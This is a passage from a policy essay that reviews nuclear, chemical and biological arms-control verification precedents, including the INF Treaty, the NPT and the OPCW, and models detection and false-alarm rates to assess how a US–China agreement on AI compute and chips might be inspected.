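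After the Cold War, the United States and Russia had more weapon material than they wanted, and a reason to show that they would not use it in weapons again. From 1996 to 2002 they worked with the IAEA on the Trilateral Initiative, a plan to put the surplus under international inspection. Secrecy was the main technical difficulty, because the agency's inspectors come from many countries and a full measurement of the radiation from a bomb component can reveal details of its design.

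The engineers addressed this by putting an "information barrier" between the detector and the inspector. The detector takes a full reading, but the barrier withholds the data and shows only whether the object passes a few agreed tests, such as whether it contains plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapon grade, and whether there is more than a set amount. Mayhew and colleagues call this attribute verification and regard it as the Initiative's most notable contribution. By the end of the Initiative, the parties had worked on approaches only for plutonium.

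An information barrier protects the host's secrets, but it requires the inspector to trust a machine's result without seeing the data behind it. The machine might accept a dummy as real if the host supplied it, or secretly record the measurements if the inspectors did. Proving to both sides that the equipment does only what it should is called authentication, and the parties did not fully solve it. Engineers who want to check what an AI chip is computing without seeing the model will have to rule out the same two kinds of cheating.

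The three parties also never settled what would make a surrender of material irreversible. Mayhew and colleagues attribute the Initiative's failure to enter into force mainly to a loss of political momentum, and partly to these unanswered questions. This is discouraging for AI in one respect, because the Initiative failed under good conditions. Relations between Washington and Moscow were far better than in 1963, the material was surplus, and neither government had to reduce the arsenal it meant to keep.

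A related programme, Megatons to Megawatts, did operate. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted weapon-grade uranium into reactor fuel, and American monitors checked the process through site visits, measurements, continuous monitoring and paperwork. The United States bought the fuel, which gave Russia a financial reason to allow this access. A later agreement to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium, enough for more than 4,000 bombs by the IAEA's measure, gave the agency a role, but the deal ran into costs and disputes over method and ended in 2016. The uranium programme suggests that great powers will accept intrusive monitoring when both gain from it, at least on material they are glad to be rid of.

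### Binding everyone else

The superpowers were much more willing to impose strict rules on others than to accept them. Scholars have explained the nonproliferation regime either as a cartel in which the nuclear powers coerce everyone else, or as a grand bargain in which other states give up the bomb in return for benefits. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that it had to be both. Some states will abstain only under pressure, and pressure works only if the superpowers apply it together. But coercion takes so many resources that they can sustain it only if most states comply voluntarily.

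One superpower could not have done this alone, because a government that Washington threatened could have turned to Moscow for fuel, trade or protection. The Quincy Institute similarly argues that sanctions do more damage when they cut off several of a country's suppliers at once.

Coe and Vaynman argue that the United States and the Soviet Union came to cooperate because they had seen what new nuclear powers did to their own alliances. France and China, for example, each had a superpower ally, tested a bomb in the early 1960s, and became harder for that ally to manage. Coe and Vaynman document that the superpowers colluded in negotiating and enforcing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also find support for their theory's predictions in a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states stayed out of the treaty or broke it.

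They conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, contrary to earlier studies. More than 30 states have explored building a bomb and only nine have one now, which is at least consistent with that conclusion. But many of those states also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them or found the project too costly, and there is no way to observe how many would have gone ahead without the treaty.

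The United States and the Soviet Union did not need to trust each other to conclude the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They did so in 1968, during the Vietnam War, when they had no agreed limit on their own arsenals. This is the most encouraging precedent for an AI agreement aimed at third countries. The United States and China could agree to keep the most dangerous models from everyone else without first agreeing to inspect each other, as long as each feared the spread of those models more than it valued supplying them to its allies.

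That condition can lapse. According to the Quincy Institute, Russia helped negotiate the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and supported UN sanctions on North Korea, but it now relies on both countries for arms in its war in Ukraine and resists pressure on them. China has called for relief from the North Korean sanctions since 2018 and has more than doubled its imports of Iranian oil since 2020. The United States also contributed by leaving the Iran deal in 2018. An AI agreement would have a parallel weakness in chip supply. A third country that lost access to American chips could turn to Chinese ones, or the reverse, as soon as either government decided a customer mattered more than the agreement.

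States without nuclear weapons complain that the weapon states never kept their side of the bargain. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Forum, No. 8* (2015), a scholarly exchange on nuclear policy, describes that side as including a promise to move credibly towards disarmament. The weapon states can point to large cuts since the Cold War. But New START has expired without a replacement, the United States has committed to spending about $1.7 trillion over 30 years on modernising its nuclear forces, and Russia and China have been expanding theirs. In 2017, frustrated governments adopted a treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright. It came into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

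Article VI requires only negotiations, so the weapon states could defend their record on legal grounds. But the complaint is fair as a judgement of what the non-weapon states were led to expect. Governments asked to give up advanced AI now, in return for later restraint by the United States and China, will know how the nuclear bargain turned out. They would have more reason to trust an agreement that limited both countries from the first day.

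### Peer status, secrecy or distrust

The Soviet Union became more willing to accept inspection as it caught up with the United States. In 1946, when it had no bomb, it rejected the proposed system outright. In 1963, when it had a large arsenal, it offered to allow three inspections a year under a test ban. If equality made great powers refuse inspection, we would expect the opposite. Two episodes are limited evidence, and the 1946 plan demanded far more than the test ban did, but they suggest that the ability to refuse matters more than equality. Nobody could force either superpower to sign, but being able to refuse did not give either one a reason to do so.

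Secrecy was one reason the nuclear powers accepted only limited obligations in most of these cases. It helped keep underground tests out of the 1963 treaty, and the voluntary offers exclude weapon sites. But secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because the Trilateral Initiative made real progress on hiding weapon designs from inspectors and was still never put into effect.

Distrust best explains the failure to reach agreement in 1946, when neither government would disarm or open up first, but it explains the 1990s poorly. The Trilateral Initiative seems to have lacked a strong reason for either government to finish it, while the uranium programme, which paid Russia, continued. For AI, this makes the size of the shared benefit at least as important as the state of relations between the United States and China.

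None of these cases is direct evidence of what China would accept. The People's Republic took no part in the Baruch negotiations, the 1963 test-ban talks or the Trilateral Initiative, and its voluntary safeguards agreement required very little of it. The evidence for the Soviet Union is better, because in 1987 it agreed to let American inspectors into its missile bases.

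## Rivals that accepted the same strict rules

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in December 1987, required both countries to destroy every ground-launched missile with a range between 500 and 5,500 km. It also let American inspectors into Soviet missile bases. It is the closest precedent for a strict US–China agreement on AI, because two superpowers accepted the same ban and the same inspections. Argentina and Brazil accepted equal inspections of their nuclear plants in 1991, and most of the world has accepted equal inspections for chemical weapons. The ban on biological weapons also put equal duties on its members, but it had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale.

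### What the superpowers gave up in 1987

Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The Soviet total included 654 SS-20s, mobile missiles with three warheads each, while every American missile carried one. A ban leaves both sides at zero, so the side that has more gives up more, which in AI would be the United States.

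The United States and the Soviet Union took years to agree on a complete ban. According to the US Department of Defense summary of the talks, the Soviet Union first proposed a ceiling of 300 missiles and aircraft on each side, counting British and French forces towards the Western total. Reagan proposed a complete ban in 1981. Moscow walked out in November 1983, as American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe, and formal talks resumed only in 1985. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on a ceiling of 100 warheads each, with none in Europe. Gorbachev accepted a complete ban in July 1987.

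Under the INF Treaty, both sides could still hit most of the same targets. Frank Carlucci, the US defence secretary, told the Senate that Moscow could re-aim its long-range missiles at Europe, and the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger said much the same. The treaty did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft, and both sides could keep the warheads and guidance systems from the missiles they destroyed. But the Foreign Service Journal (2020) attributes the deal partly to Soviet fears that the American missiles could destroy command posts in Moscow without warning. The Soviet Union therefore gave up weapons it could replace to remove a threat it took very seriously.

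### The access they allowed

Before 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union had almost no experience of inspecting each other. The only recent precedent was a 1986 agreement among 35 countries on military exercises, which led to five inspections in 1987. The INF Treaty gave the two countries the right to more than 340 inspections in its first year, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), the official history of the American inspection agency. Within the first 60 days, ten-person American teams could visit 130 sites in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, and Soviet teams could visit 31 sites in the United States and five Western European countries.

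Each side could also station up to 30 inspectors permanently at a former missile plant in the other country. Around the clock, the Americans watched the gates of a factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and the Soviets watched one at Magna in Utah. By the time inspections ended, the United States had carried out 851 and the Soviet Union and its successor states 540, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). Early American estimates were that this access would require up to 400 staff and more than $120 million a year.

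Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the banned SS-20 missile looked the same from the outside as the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two carried different warheads, so engineers built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons they gave off.

Inspectors could go only to sites the treaty listed. Each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. Inspections stopped on 31 May 2001, although the ban had no end date. The 1988 Los Angeles Times commentary *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* had warned that politicians were overselling on-site inspection and that it could prove the treaty's main weakness.

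### The 9M729

The violation that ended the INF Treaty came after the treaty's inspections had ended. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) gives the American account. Russia probably began to develop a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. The treaty let both countries test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, whatever their range. Russia fired the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each kind of test looked legal by itself, so an inspector at the test site might not have noticed anything wrong, but together the tests let Russia develop a mobile missile of forbidden range.

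American intelligence noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008 without help from inspectors. Washington raised it with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia in July 2014. Russia began to deploy the missile around December 2016, so the United States had about eight years' warning, which is timely by any standard arms controllers have used.

The two governments could not settle the matter. Russia did not acknowledge the missile until the United States published its name in late 2017, and then said it flew less than 480 km. In January 2019 Russia offered to display the missile if the United States showed that its launchers in Romania could not fire banned cruise missiles. American officials refused because a display would not show how far the missile could fly. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it covers before its fuel runs out, which depends partly on its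 altitude and path. The United States gave Russia the coordinates of the tests but published little of its evidence, so outsiders have mostly had to trust American intelligence.

The treaty's commission for such disputes had met 26 times by 2001, but it did not take up the 9M729 until November 2016, more than two years after the public accusation. Mayhew and colleagues think that disputes become much harder to resolve once they are public, and advise governments to raise them early and in private. Doing so might have helped, but by 2016 Russia had finished testing the missile and had little reason to give it up.

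James Mattis, the US defence secretary, said in 2017 that Russia's violation would not give it a "significant military advantage", though it could erode the foundations of other agreements. The United States could have tolerated the violation under the looser standard that Washington and Moscow applied to their long-range weapons, but it withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. Even a minor violation breaks a total ban, so the government that discovers one has to act or accept that the ban no longer binds its rival.

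Third countries also contributed to the treaty's collapse. *The INF Treaty*, an article in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, recounts that in 2007 Moscow tried, with Washington's blessing, to persuade other states to join the ban, and decided to cheat when that failed. This fits poorly with the American timeline, in which development of the banned missile began before 2007. But President Trump also cited China's missiles when he announced the withdrawal in 2018. The ban applied to both rivals while China built the weapons freely, and in the end neither wanted to keep it.

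### Why a ban is easier to verify than a ceiling

The superpowers made inspection simpler by agreeing to ban medium-range missiles entirely. As the Los Angeles Times explained in *Cheating on Arms Treaty Not Worth It, Experts Say*, even a single missile would then be a violation.

Suppose a country may keep 100 missiles and secretly has 110. An inspector who finds ten missiles at a base can't tell whether the country has exceeded its limit. To prove a breach, inspectors would have to count the missiles at every base at nearly the same time, since missiles on trucks can move between visits. Under a total ban, finding one missile would prove a breach. If the country hid one missile at each of ten of 100 possible sites, inspectors who visited 20 sites at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one.

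A ban also makes violations harder to hide. Under a ceiling, a country has good reasons to run missile factories, train crews and store spare parts for its legal weapons. The INF Treaty banned production, flight tests and launchers as well as the missiles, so any of these would have been evidence of a violation. It also covered every missile of a banned type, even one altered to fly a different distance.

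Governments can get part of this benefit under a ceiling if they list every legal item. Mayhew and colleagues describe how later treaties tracked each missile from the day it entered the accounts until its destruction. Once such a list exists, any missile not on it is illegal, so finding one is enough to prove a breach. Inspectors still have to find it, and a ban does not help them know where to look.

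### Argentina and Brazil

In the 1970s and 1980s Argentina and Brazil each built plants to enrich uranium outside international inspection. Neither had a bomb, but Brazil's armed forces had dug a deep shaft in the Amazon that could have been used for a nuclear test. President Collor closed it in 1990. In 1991 the two countries promised to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes, though they kept their enrichment plants. They also set up a joint inspection agency, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

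Brazil and Argentina inspect each other's nuclear facilities. The IAEA also inspects both countries under a four-party agreement that came into force in 1994. The agreement covers all nuclear material in both countries, so two near-equals are subject to the strict safeguards that the Non-Proliferation Treaty imposes on states without nuclear weapons.

Argentina and Brazil had long refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they considered it discriminatory. They accepted its detection standard on equal terms before joining the treaty itself, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. This is the best evidence that near-equal rivals can accept strict inspection even while they refuse to join a treaty on unequal terms.

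Inspectors have found no diversion of material. The main dispute came in 2004, when Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende plant to protect the design, and IAEA inspectors wanted to see more. Brazil and the IAEA reached a compromise within the year. Neither Brazil nor Argentina has accepted the Additional Protocol, so inspectors can give stronger assurance about declared material than about hidden work.

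By the time Argentina and Brazil set up their inspection agency, their rivalry had largely ended. They had resolved a long dispute over dams on the Paraná River in 1979, and Brazil had supported Argentina diplomatically during the Falklands War. After civilian governments returned, the two presidents toured each other's enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988. Inspections then confirmed trust that already existed. They also helped both countries buy foreign nuclear technology, which suppliers had been restricting. The United States and China have reached no comparable settlement.

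### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, bans the weapons for every member and gives none a privileged status. Its 193 members include the United States, Russia and China. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of them Russian and American, and had destroyed them all by July 2023, with inspectors watching.

The United States and China accept the same ban and the same inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and they do much of their routine work at civilian chemical plants, because many weapon ingredients have ordinary uses. The convention therefore defines a weapon partly by its purpose. A toxic chemical is legal if its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The chemicals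 with the fewest peaceful uses face the tightest limits, and each member may keep no more than one tonne of them in total.

Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site on another member's territory. The accused government cannot refuse, although it can shield sensitive equipment and papers. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. On paper, this is one of the most intrusive rights that rival powers have granted each other, but no government has ever used it.

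A challenge amounts to a public accusation, which may be wrong. In 1993, the United States claimed that the Chinese ship *Yinhe* was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. A search in a Saudi port found none, and the incident angered Beijing for years. A government that demands an inspection may also have to reveal the source of its suspicions, and can expect a challenge in return. The United States has also weakened the right to demand inspections, with a 1998 law that allows the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

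The unused right may still have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure that. The INF Treaty instead gave each side a yearly quota of short-notice visits that required no accusation. The quotas came to 185 visits for each side over 13 years. Inspectors under an AI agreement would probably do more with a modest quota than with an unlimited right that requires an accusation.

Members have violated the convention. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators concluded that its air force later used sarin and chlorine. Chlorine has ordinary industrial uses, so its presence in the country did not prove a violation unless someone used it as a weapon. In 2018, a former Russian spy was poisoned in Britain with a Soviet-designed nerve agent. The OPCW confirmed the substance, and the British government blamed Russia,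 which denied it. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 and voted Russia off the executive council in 2023, but neither penalty was severe. The convention has worked much better for destroying declared weapons than for finding hidden ones or punishing those who used them.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, also applies the same ban to every member, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The United States had closed its own biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because it thought nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary. Moscow opposed inspections, and Western governments did not think they were worth a fight over a weapon of marginal military value.

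The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three sponsors, expanded its programme after signing. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, many at institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected the truth, but the convention gave it no way to send inspectors. The West learned the scale of the programme when a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

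A ban can make cheating more attractive, because the only country with the weapon has an advantage it would lack if everyone had it. Coats thought Russia secretly built the 9M729 to gain this kind of advantage while the treaty constrained the United States. Without inspectors, cheating carries little risk.

Inspections might not have been enough either. After the defection, British and American teams visited several Soviet institutes, where their hosts denied everything and said the suspicious equipment was for vaccine work, which can use the same fermenters as weapons production. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the convention, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. American officials could make the same two objections to inspecting data centres.

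### Whether a ban would help with AI chips

An AI agreement would be unlikely to ban AI chips altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes strict bans on training runs above a set amount of computing, on research that could lead to AI far beyond human ability, and on keeping many chips outside monitored buildings, but it would still let people use existing models. Very large numbers of chips would remain in legal use, so an inspector who found one could not conclude from that alone that anyone had broken the agreement.

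A forbidden training run leaves behind a model, but the model is a file of numbers that does not record how much computing went into it. A very capable model would be suspicious, but its owner could say that better algorithms had made it possible to train with less computing. The dispute over the 9M729 was similar, because both sides could see the missile but disagreed about a property that nobody could determine by looking at it. Fujimoto and Benz make the broader point that arms control has relied on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, and that AI has no comparable test for dangerous systems.

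Registration would recover some of the advantage. If every chip above a small allowance had to be listed and kept in a monitored building, unlisted chips would become the banned item. Scher and colleagues set the allowance at the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors who found a warehouse with 10,000 unlisted chips could prove a breach by counting the chips in that building, without counting those in the rest of the country or knowing what the chips were computing. A single missing chip would mean very little, however, because chips break, get lost and change hands, whereas a single unlisted missile is dangerous enough to be alarming.

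A list of registered chips does not show what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to check. Devices on the cables between chips could record the data passing through, and meters could compare a data centre's power use with what its declared work should need. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared training run on computers that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. These methods test whether a declaration is true, as the chemical inspectors do at a civilian plant, and they need constant access. Most are still unproven, and the options closest to ready are whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary spying.

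A broader ban would be easier to verify. If two countries agreed to switch off every large AI data centre, any still running would be a violation, and its electricity use might reveal it. But the countries would also lose the chips' legal uses, which make up most of what they are used for. The superpowers could accept a complete ban on missiles such as the SS-20 in 1987 because those missiles had no civilian use.

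Secrecy is also less of a drawback for a country that cheats on an AI agreement. Kenneth Adelman, who had run the US arms control agency, argued in the Los Angeles Times that the Soviet Union had little reason to hide medium-range missiles, because they were meant to frighten Western Europe and could not do so if hidden. A secret AI system could still write software, find weaknesses in a rival's networks or speed up research.

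### What the successes had in common

Three conditions recur in explanations of why rivals accepted strict inspection. The rivals gave up something of low military value, they had largely settled their political quarrel, and inspectors could tell banned objects from legal ones.

| Agreement | Military value of what members gave up | Relations beforehand | Telling banned from legal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
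| INF Treaty | Other missiles could do the job | Improving, but still rivals | Mostly possible; one pair needed a neutron test | All declared missiles destroyed; Russia later built a new one |
| ABACC | Neither country had a bomb | Largely settled | Possible by measuring material | No known diversion |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Low for the great powers, higher for Syria | Cold War over | Possible for the worst agents, hard for chlorine | Declared stocks destroyed; some use since |
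| Biological Weapons Convention | Low in American eyes, high in Soviet ones | Temporary thaw | Very hard | Large secret programme |

Low military value is the condition that best fits the agreements that worked, but it is hard to judge in advance. In the early 1970s, Washington and Moscow reached opposite conclusions about the military value of biological weapons. An outsider can also call a weapon unimportant only because its owner agreed to give it up, which makes the explanation circular.

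The evidence that rivals need a political settlement first is mixed. Argentina and Brazil fit that pattern well. But the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty four years after the talks had collapsed, while they still had thousands of warheads aimed at each other. Improving relations and a Soviet leader who wanted a deal seem to have been enough.

The biological convention differs fairly clearly from the other agreements because it covered objects whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Political scientists have since built a theory around whether such uses can be distinguished. The convention also had no inspectors, partly because governments thought inspection would be so difficult. This one case cannot show whether the lack of inspectors or the difficulty of telling uses apart mattered more.

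Three yes-or-no conditions can combine in eight ways, and four agreements can cover at most four of those combinations. There are few other cases to consult. Baker counts only two major arms agreements outside the nuclear field since the Second World War that required verification: the chemical convention and a now-abandoned treaty on conventional forces in Europe. The existing agreements are also a biased sample, because most rivals who could not accept inspection never signed anything.

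These cases therefore do not show that strict inspection between rivals requires all three conditions, but none of these rivals accepted strict inspection of something that both considered decisive and could not replace. Advanced AI may well be both decisive and irreplaceable, relations between the United States and China are tense, and a chip in legal use looks the same as one in illegal use. A strict AI agreement thus starts in a worse position than the INF Treaty did on all three conditions. Governments might accept more if they came to believe that the technology could harm its owner as badly as its target, but none of the four agreements tests that.

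Inspection can spread from less important weapons to more important ones. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspection of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted it for the more important long-range ones. The 1991 START treaty reused much of what their inspectors had learned, although it set ceilings and used the looser standard. A comparable first step on AI would have to limit something that each government could do without but that worried the other enough to justify inspection.

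## What theory says about inspection between equals

We can roughly estimate how reliably inspectors must detect violations to deter a government by comparing what it would gain from breaking the agreement with what it would lose if caught. Detection must be much more reliable for a peer than for a third country that others can easily punish.

### When cheating does not pay

Let G be the gain from a violation that nobody detects. Let L be the loss if inspectors detect it in time, so that other governments can stop the project and penalise the cheat. Complying counts as zero. If p is the chance of timely detection, the average payoff from cheating is

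(1 − p)G − pL

This is negative, and cheating does not pay, when

p > G/(G + L)

| Case | G | L | Chance of timely detection required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third country facing heavy sanctions | 1 | 9 | More than 10% |
| Gain and loss equal | 1 | 1 | More than 50% |
| A peer seeking a decisive advantage, hard to punish | 9 | 1 | More than 90% |

Only the ratio of G to L matters. Nobody has measured either for a real government, so the table illustrates the logic and provides no estimates.

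By this calculation, the IAEA asks more of its inspectors than deterrence requires. Its "low" detection level is 20%, twice the figure for the third country, and its "high" level of 90% matches the figure for the peer. But the first row may overstate the effect of sanctions. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite them, and a government that expects an invasion may value a first bomb at much more than 1. Inspectors cannot know in advance which governments place that value on a bomb, so there is reason to inspect them all to a high standard.

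The formula assumes that the government knows all three numbers, cares only about the average outcome and expects certain punishment if inspectors find the project. It also assumes inspectors never raise a false alarm. In practice, a government acts on its own estimate of p, so inspectors who would catch nine cheats in ten deter little if a leader trusts his engineers to fool them. A government that suspects its rival of cheating also has more to gain from cheating itself, because compliance would leave it behind.

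Timing matters more for a peer than for anyone else. Suppose inspectors have a chance q of finding the project in time and a chance r of finding it only after it has paid off. A government whose project they find late keeps G but still suffers L. Cheating then does not pay when

(1 − q)G < (q + r)L

Late detection alone is enough to deter the third country in the table if its chance is above one in nine, because the sanctions outweigh the prize. It is almost useless against the peer. Even if inspectors were certain to find the project eventually, they would still need an 89% chance of finding it in time, compared with 90% without late detection. Daley writes that a system that finds a forbidden training run only after the model has been trained and copied provides "information, not a warning". The penalty might also shrink with delay, since a state that had gained a decisive advantage would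 be harder to punish.

Inspectors usually get more than one chance to find a project. If the project takes six months to pay off and inspectors make independent checks every month, each check needs about a 32% chance of finding it to reach 90% overall. To reach the third country's 10%, a chance of less than 2% per check is enough.

### What false alarms do between peers

More sensitive checks tend to produce more false alarms. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of wrongly indicating a violation, a state that complies all year has a 46% chance of facing at least one false accusation (1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>). If the United States and China inspect each other this way and both comply, there is a 71% chance that at least one of them is falsely accused within the year. Over five years, each would have a 95% chance of facing at least one false accusation.

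False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state that may suffer the penalty anyway has less reason to comply. If f is the chance that a complying state gets punished, the condition becomes

p > (G + fL)/(G + L)

If f, the chance of a false alarm, is 46%, the required chance of timely detection rises from 50% to 73% when gain and loss are equal, and from 90% to 95% for the peer. It rises most for the third country, from 10% to 51%, because a wrongly imposed penalty would be so heavy. These figures exaggerate the problem, since governments rarely impose a full penalty after one alarm.

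How a government should interpret an alarm also depends on how much it already suspected its rival. Suppose a monthly check has a 32% chance of catching real cheating and a 5% chance of a false alarm. After one alarm, a government that thought its rival had a 1% chance of cheating should raise that to about 6%, while one that started at 50% should raise it to about 86%. Suspicion between Washington and Beijing may already be high. Two American analysts, Dodge and Hochberg (2026), write that China favours AI arms control partly because "Beijing intends to cheat". Readers who agree with them would take almost any alarm as confirmation.

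A third country that faces a false accusation can do little except allow more inspection, but a peer can suspend inspections, make accusations of its own or use the dispute as an excuse to leave the agreement. The mistaken search of a single ship, the *Yinhe*, angered Beijing for years.

Inspectors could make fewer false accusations by following up each alarm with a second check before accusing anyone. If the second check is independent and equally accurate, the chance of a false accusation in a year falls from 46% to about 3%. But the chance of catching a real six-month project also falls, from 90% to just under half. To avoid that loss, the second check has to be much more thorough than the first, which means letting inspectors see more.

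### Access that reassures can also expose

Two rivals that needed a 90% chance of detecting cheating could in principle admit enough inspectors to reach it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why rivals seldom do.

They model a state that might secretly arm and a rival that watches it. In each round, the rival either offers terms or turns to conflict, which may mean an arms race, sanctions or war. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to start a secret weapon project. The project costs k and has a chance λ of succeeding in that round, and the rival has a chance τ of detecting it. The state keeps the agreement if

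δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλV − k

Here S is the value the two sides create by avoiding arms and conflict, which is also the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance. V is how much better off the state would be after succeeding than after being punished, and δ is how much it cares about the next round compared with this one. The term in square brackets is the chance that the state loses its reward, either because the rival detects the project or because the project succeeds and becomes public.

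Leaving out k and δ, suppose a project has a 10% chance of succeeding each round, and success is worth three times the value of the agreement. The rival then needs at least a 22% chance of detecting the project each round. If success is worth five times as much as the agreement, the rival needs 44%. If success is worth three times as much but the chance of success is 20% per round, the rival needs 50%. An agreement on a technology that rewards cheats richly and quickly, as many people expect of advanced AI, therefore needs very close monitoring.

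Coe and Vaynman reach the surprising result that if admitting inspectors did not reduce a state's security, some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The two sides could add inspectors until cheating was no longer worthwhile, and both would save the cost of an arms race.

Inspectors also learn things unrelated to compliance. A visit to a base may reveal how to attack it, and if the rival learns enough, it may do better by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. An agreement is therefore possible only if some level of access can make the inspecting side confident of compliance without making the inspected side unsafe. The basic model in Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* lets only one side arm, but the paper's appendix finds that the main results still hold when both sides can, as with two peers.

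Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. To confirm that the programmes had ended, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons work and also protected him personally. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had reportedly infiltrated inspection teams. Senior American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. On this account, the war resulted partly from a mistaken belief that better access would have corrected, but that access would have endangered Saddam's life.

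Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its army and air force because it would have revealed how weak they were. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that American and Soviet inspectors could go anywhere at any time, but later realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. Negotiators reached the INF Treaty after narrowing this access, partly by using a sensor that did not reveal the design of legal missiles.

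Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races and does not show how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The Soviet side of the INF case suggests that the trade-off depends partly on leaders' judgement. Soviet political leaders changed their minds about inspection when they decided that their generals were mostly hiding incompetence. The missile factories held the same secrets as before, but the leaders no longer believed that exposing them would do much harm.

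### Why AI may be a hard case

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argue that two features of a technology can make the trade-off better or worse. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military uses from civilian ones. If the two look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. The second is how far the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy. The more uses it has, the more unrelated secrets an inspector might come across.

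| | Few uses, kept apart from other activities | Many uses across the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Missiles in silos: satellites can do most of the work | Warships and aircraft: limits can work with spying or restricted visits |
| Military use hard to recognise | Uranium enrichment: close inspection reveals little else | Biotechnology, cyber weapons and space systems: the "dead zone" for arms control |

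Nuclear inspection is intrusive, but an inspector in a reactor learns almost nothing about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal reactor technology, but not that they would learn about West Germany's defences.

Space technology had no such separation by the 1970s. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on limits for weapons that destroy satellites. Soviet negotiators wanted to include the American space shuttle, because a spacecraft that can meet a satellite to repair it can also disable it. The Americans could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless without revealing too much.

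Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. The same model can plan deliveries or coordinate drones, and to check what it is for, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it. They call proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed when applied to the large general-purpose models on which other systems are built.

Their argument is strongest against agreements that would ban military AI and permit civilian AI. A ceiling on the computing power used for training would apply to both, so inspectors would need to know only how large a training run was, not what the model was for. Daley places large computing clusters between missile silos and biology laboratories. Their power use and cooling make them easier to find than a laboratory, but the same machines may also do secret government work. A compute ceiling therefore makes it easier to tell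 permitted from forbidden activity, but does little to protect other secrets in the same building.

A technology can also become easier to inspect. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited missiles in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. The Soviet Union had also moved many of its missiles into silos, where nobody would confuse them with space rockets. Governments could similarly require the largest training runs to take place in buildings used for nothing else, if they were willing to bear the cost. Vaynman and Volpe suggest an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies would put recognisable hardware or markers in military systems. That could help limit weapons, but it would not constrain a civilian laboratory that trained a dangerous model.

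### Who decides what is adequate

Daley's essay examines a modest agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing and let the other monitor it. The agreement is meant to reduce surprise and would not stop anyone from building a more capable model.

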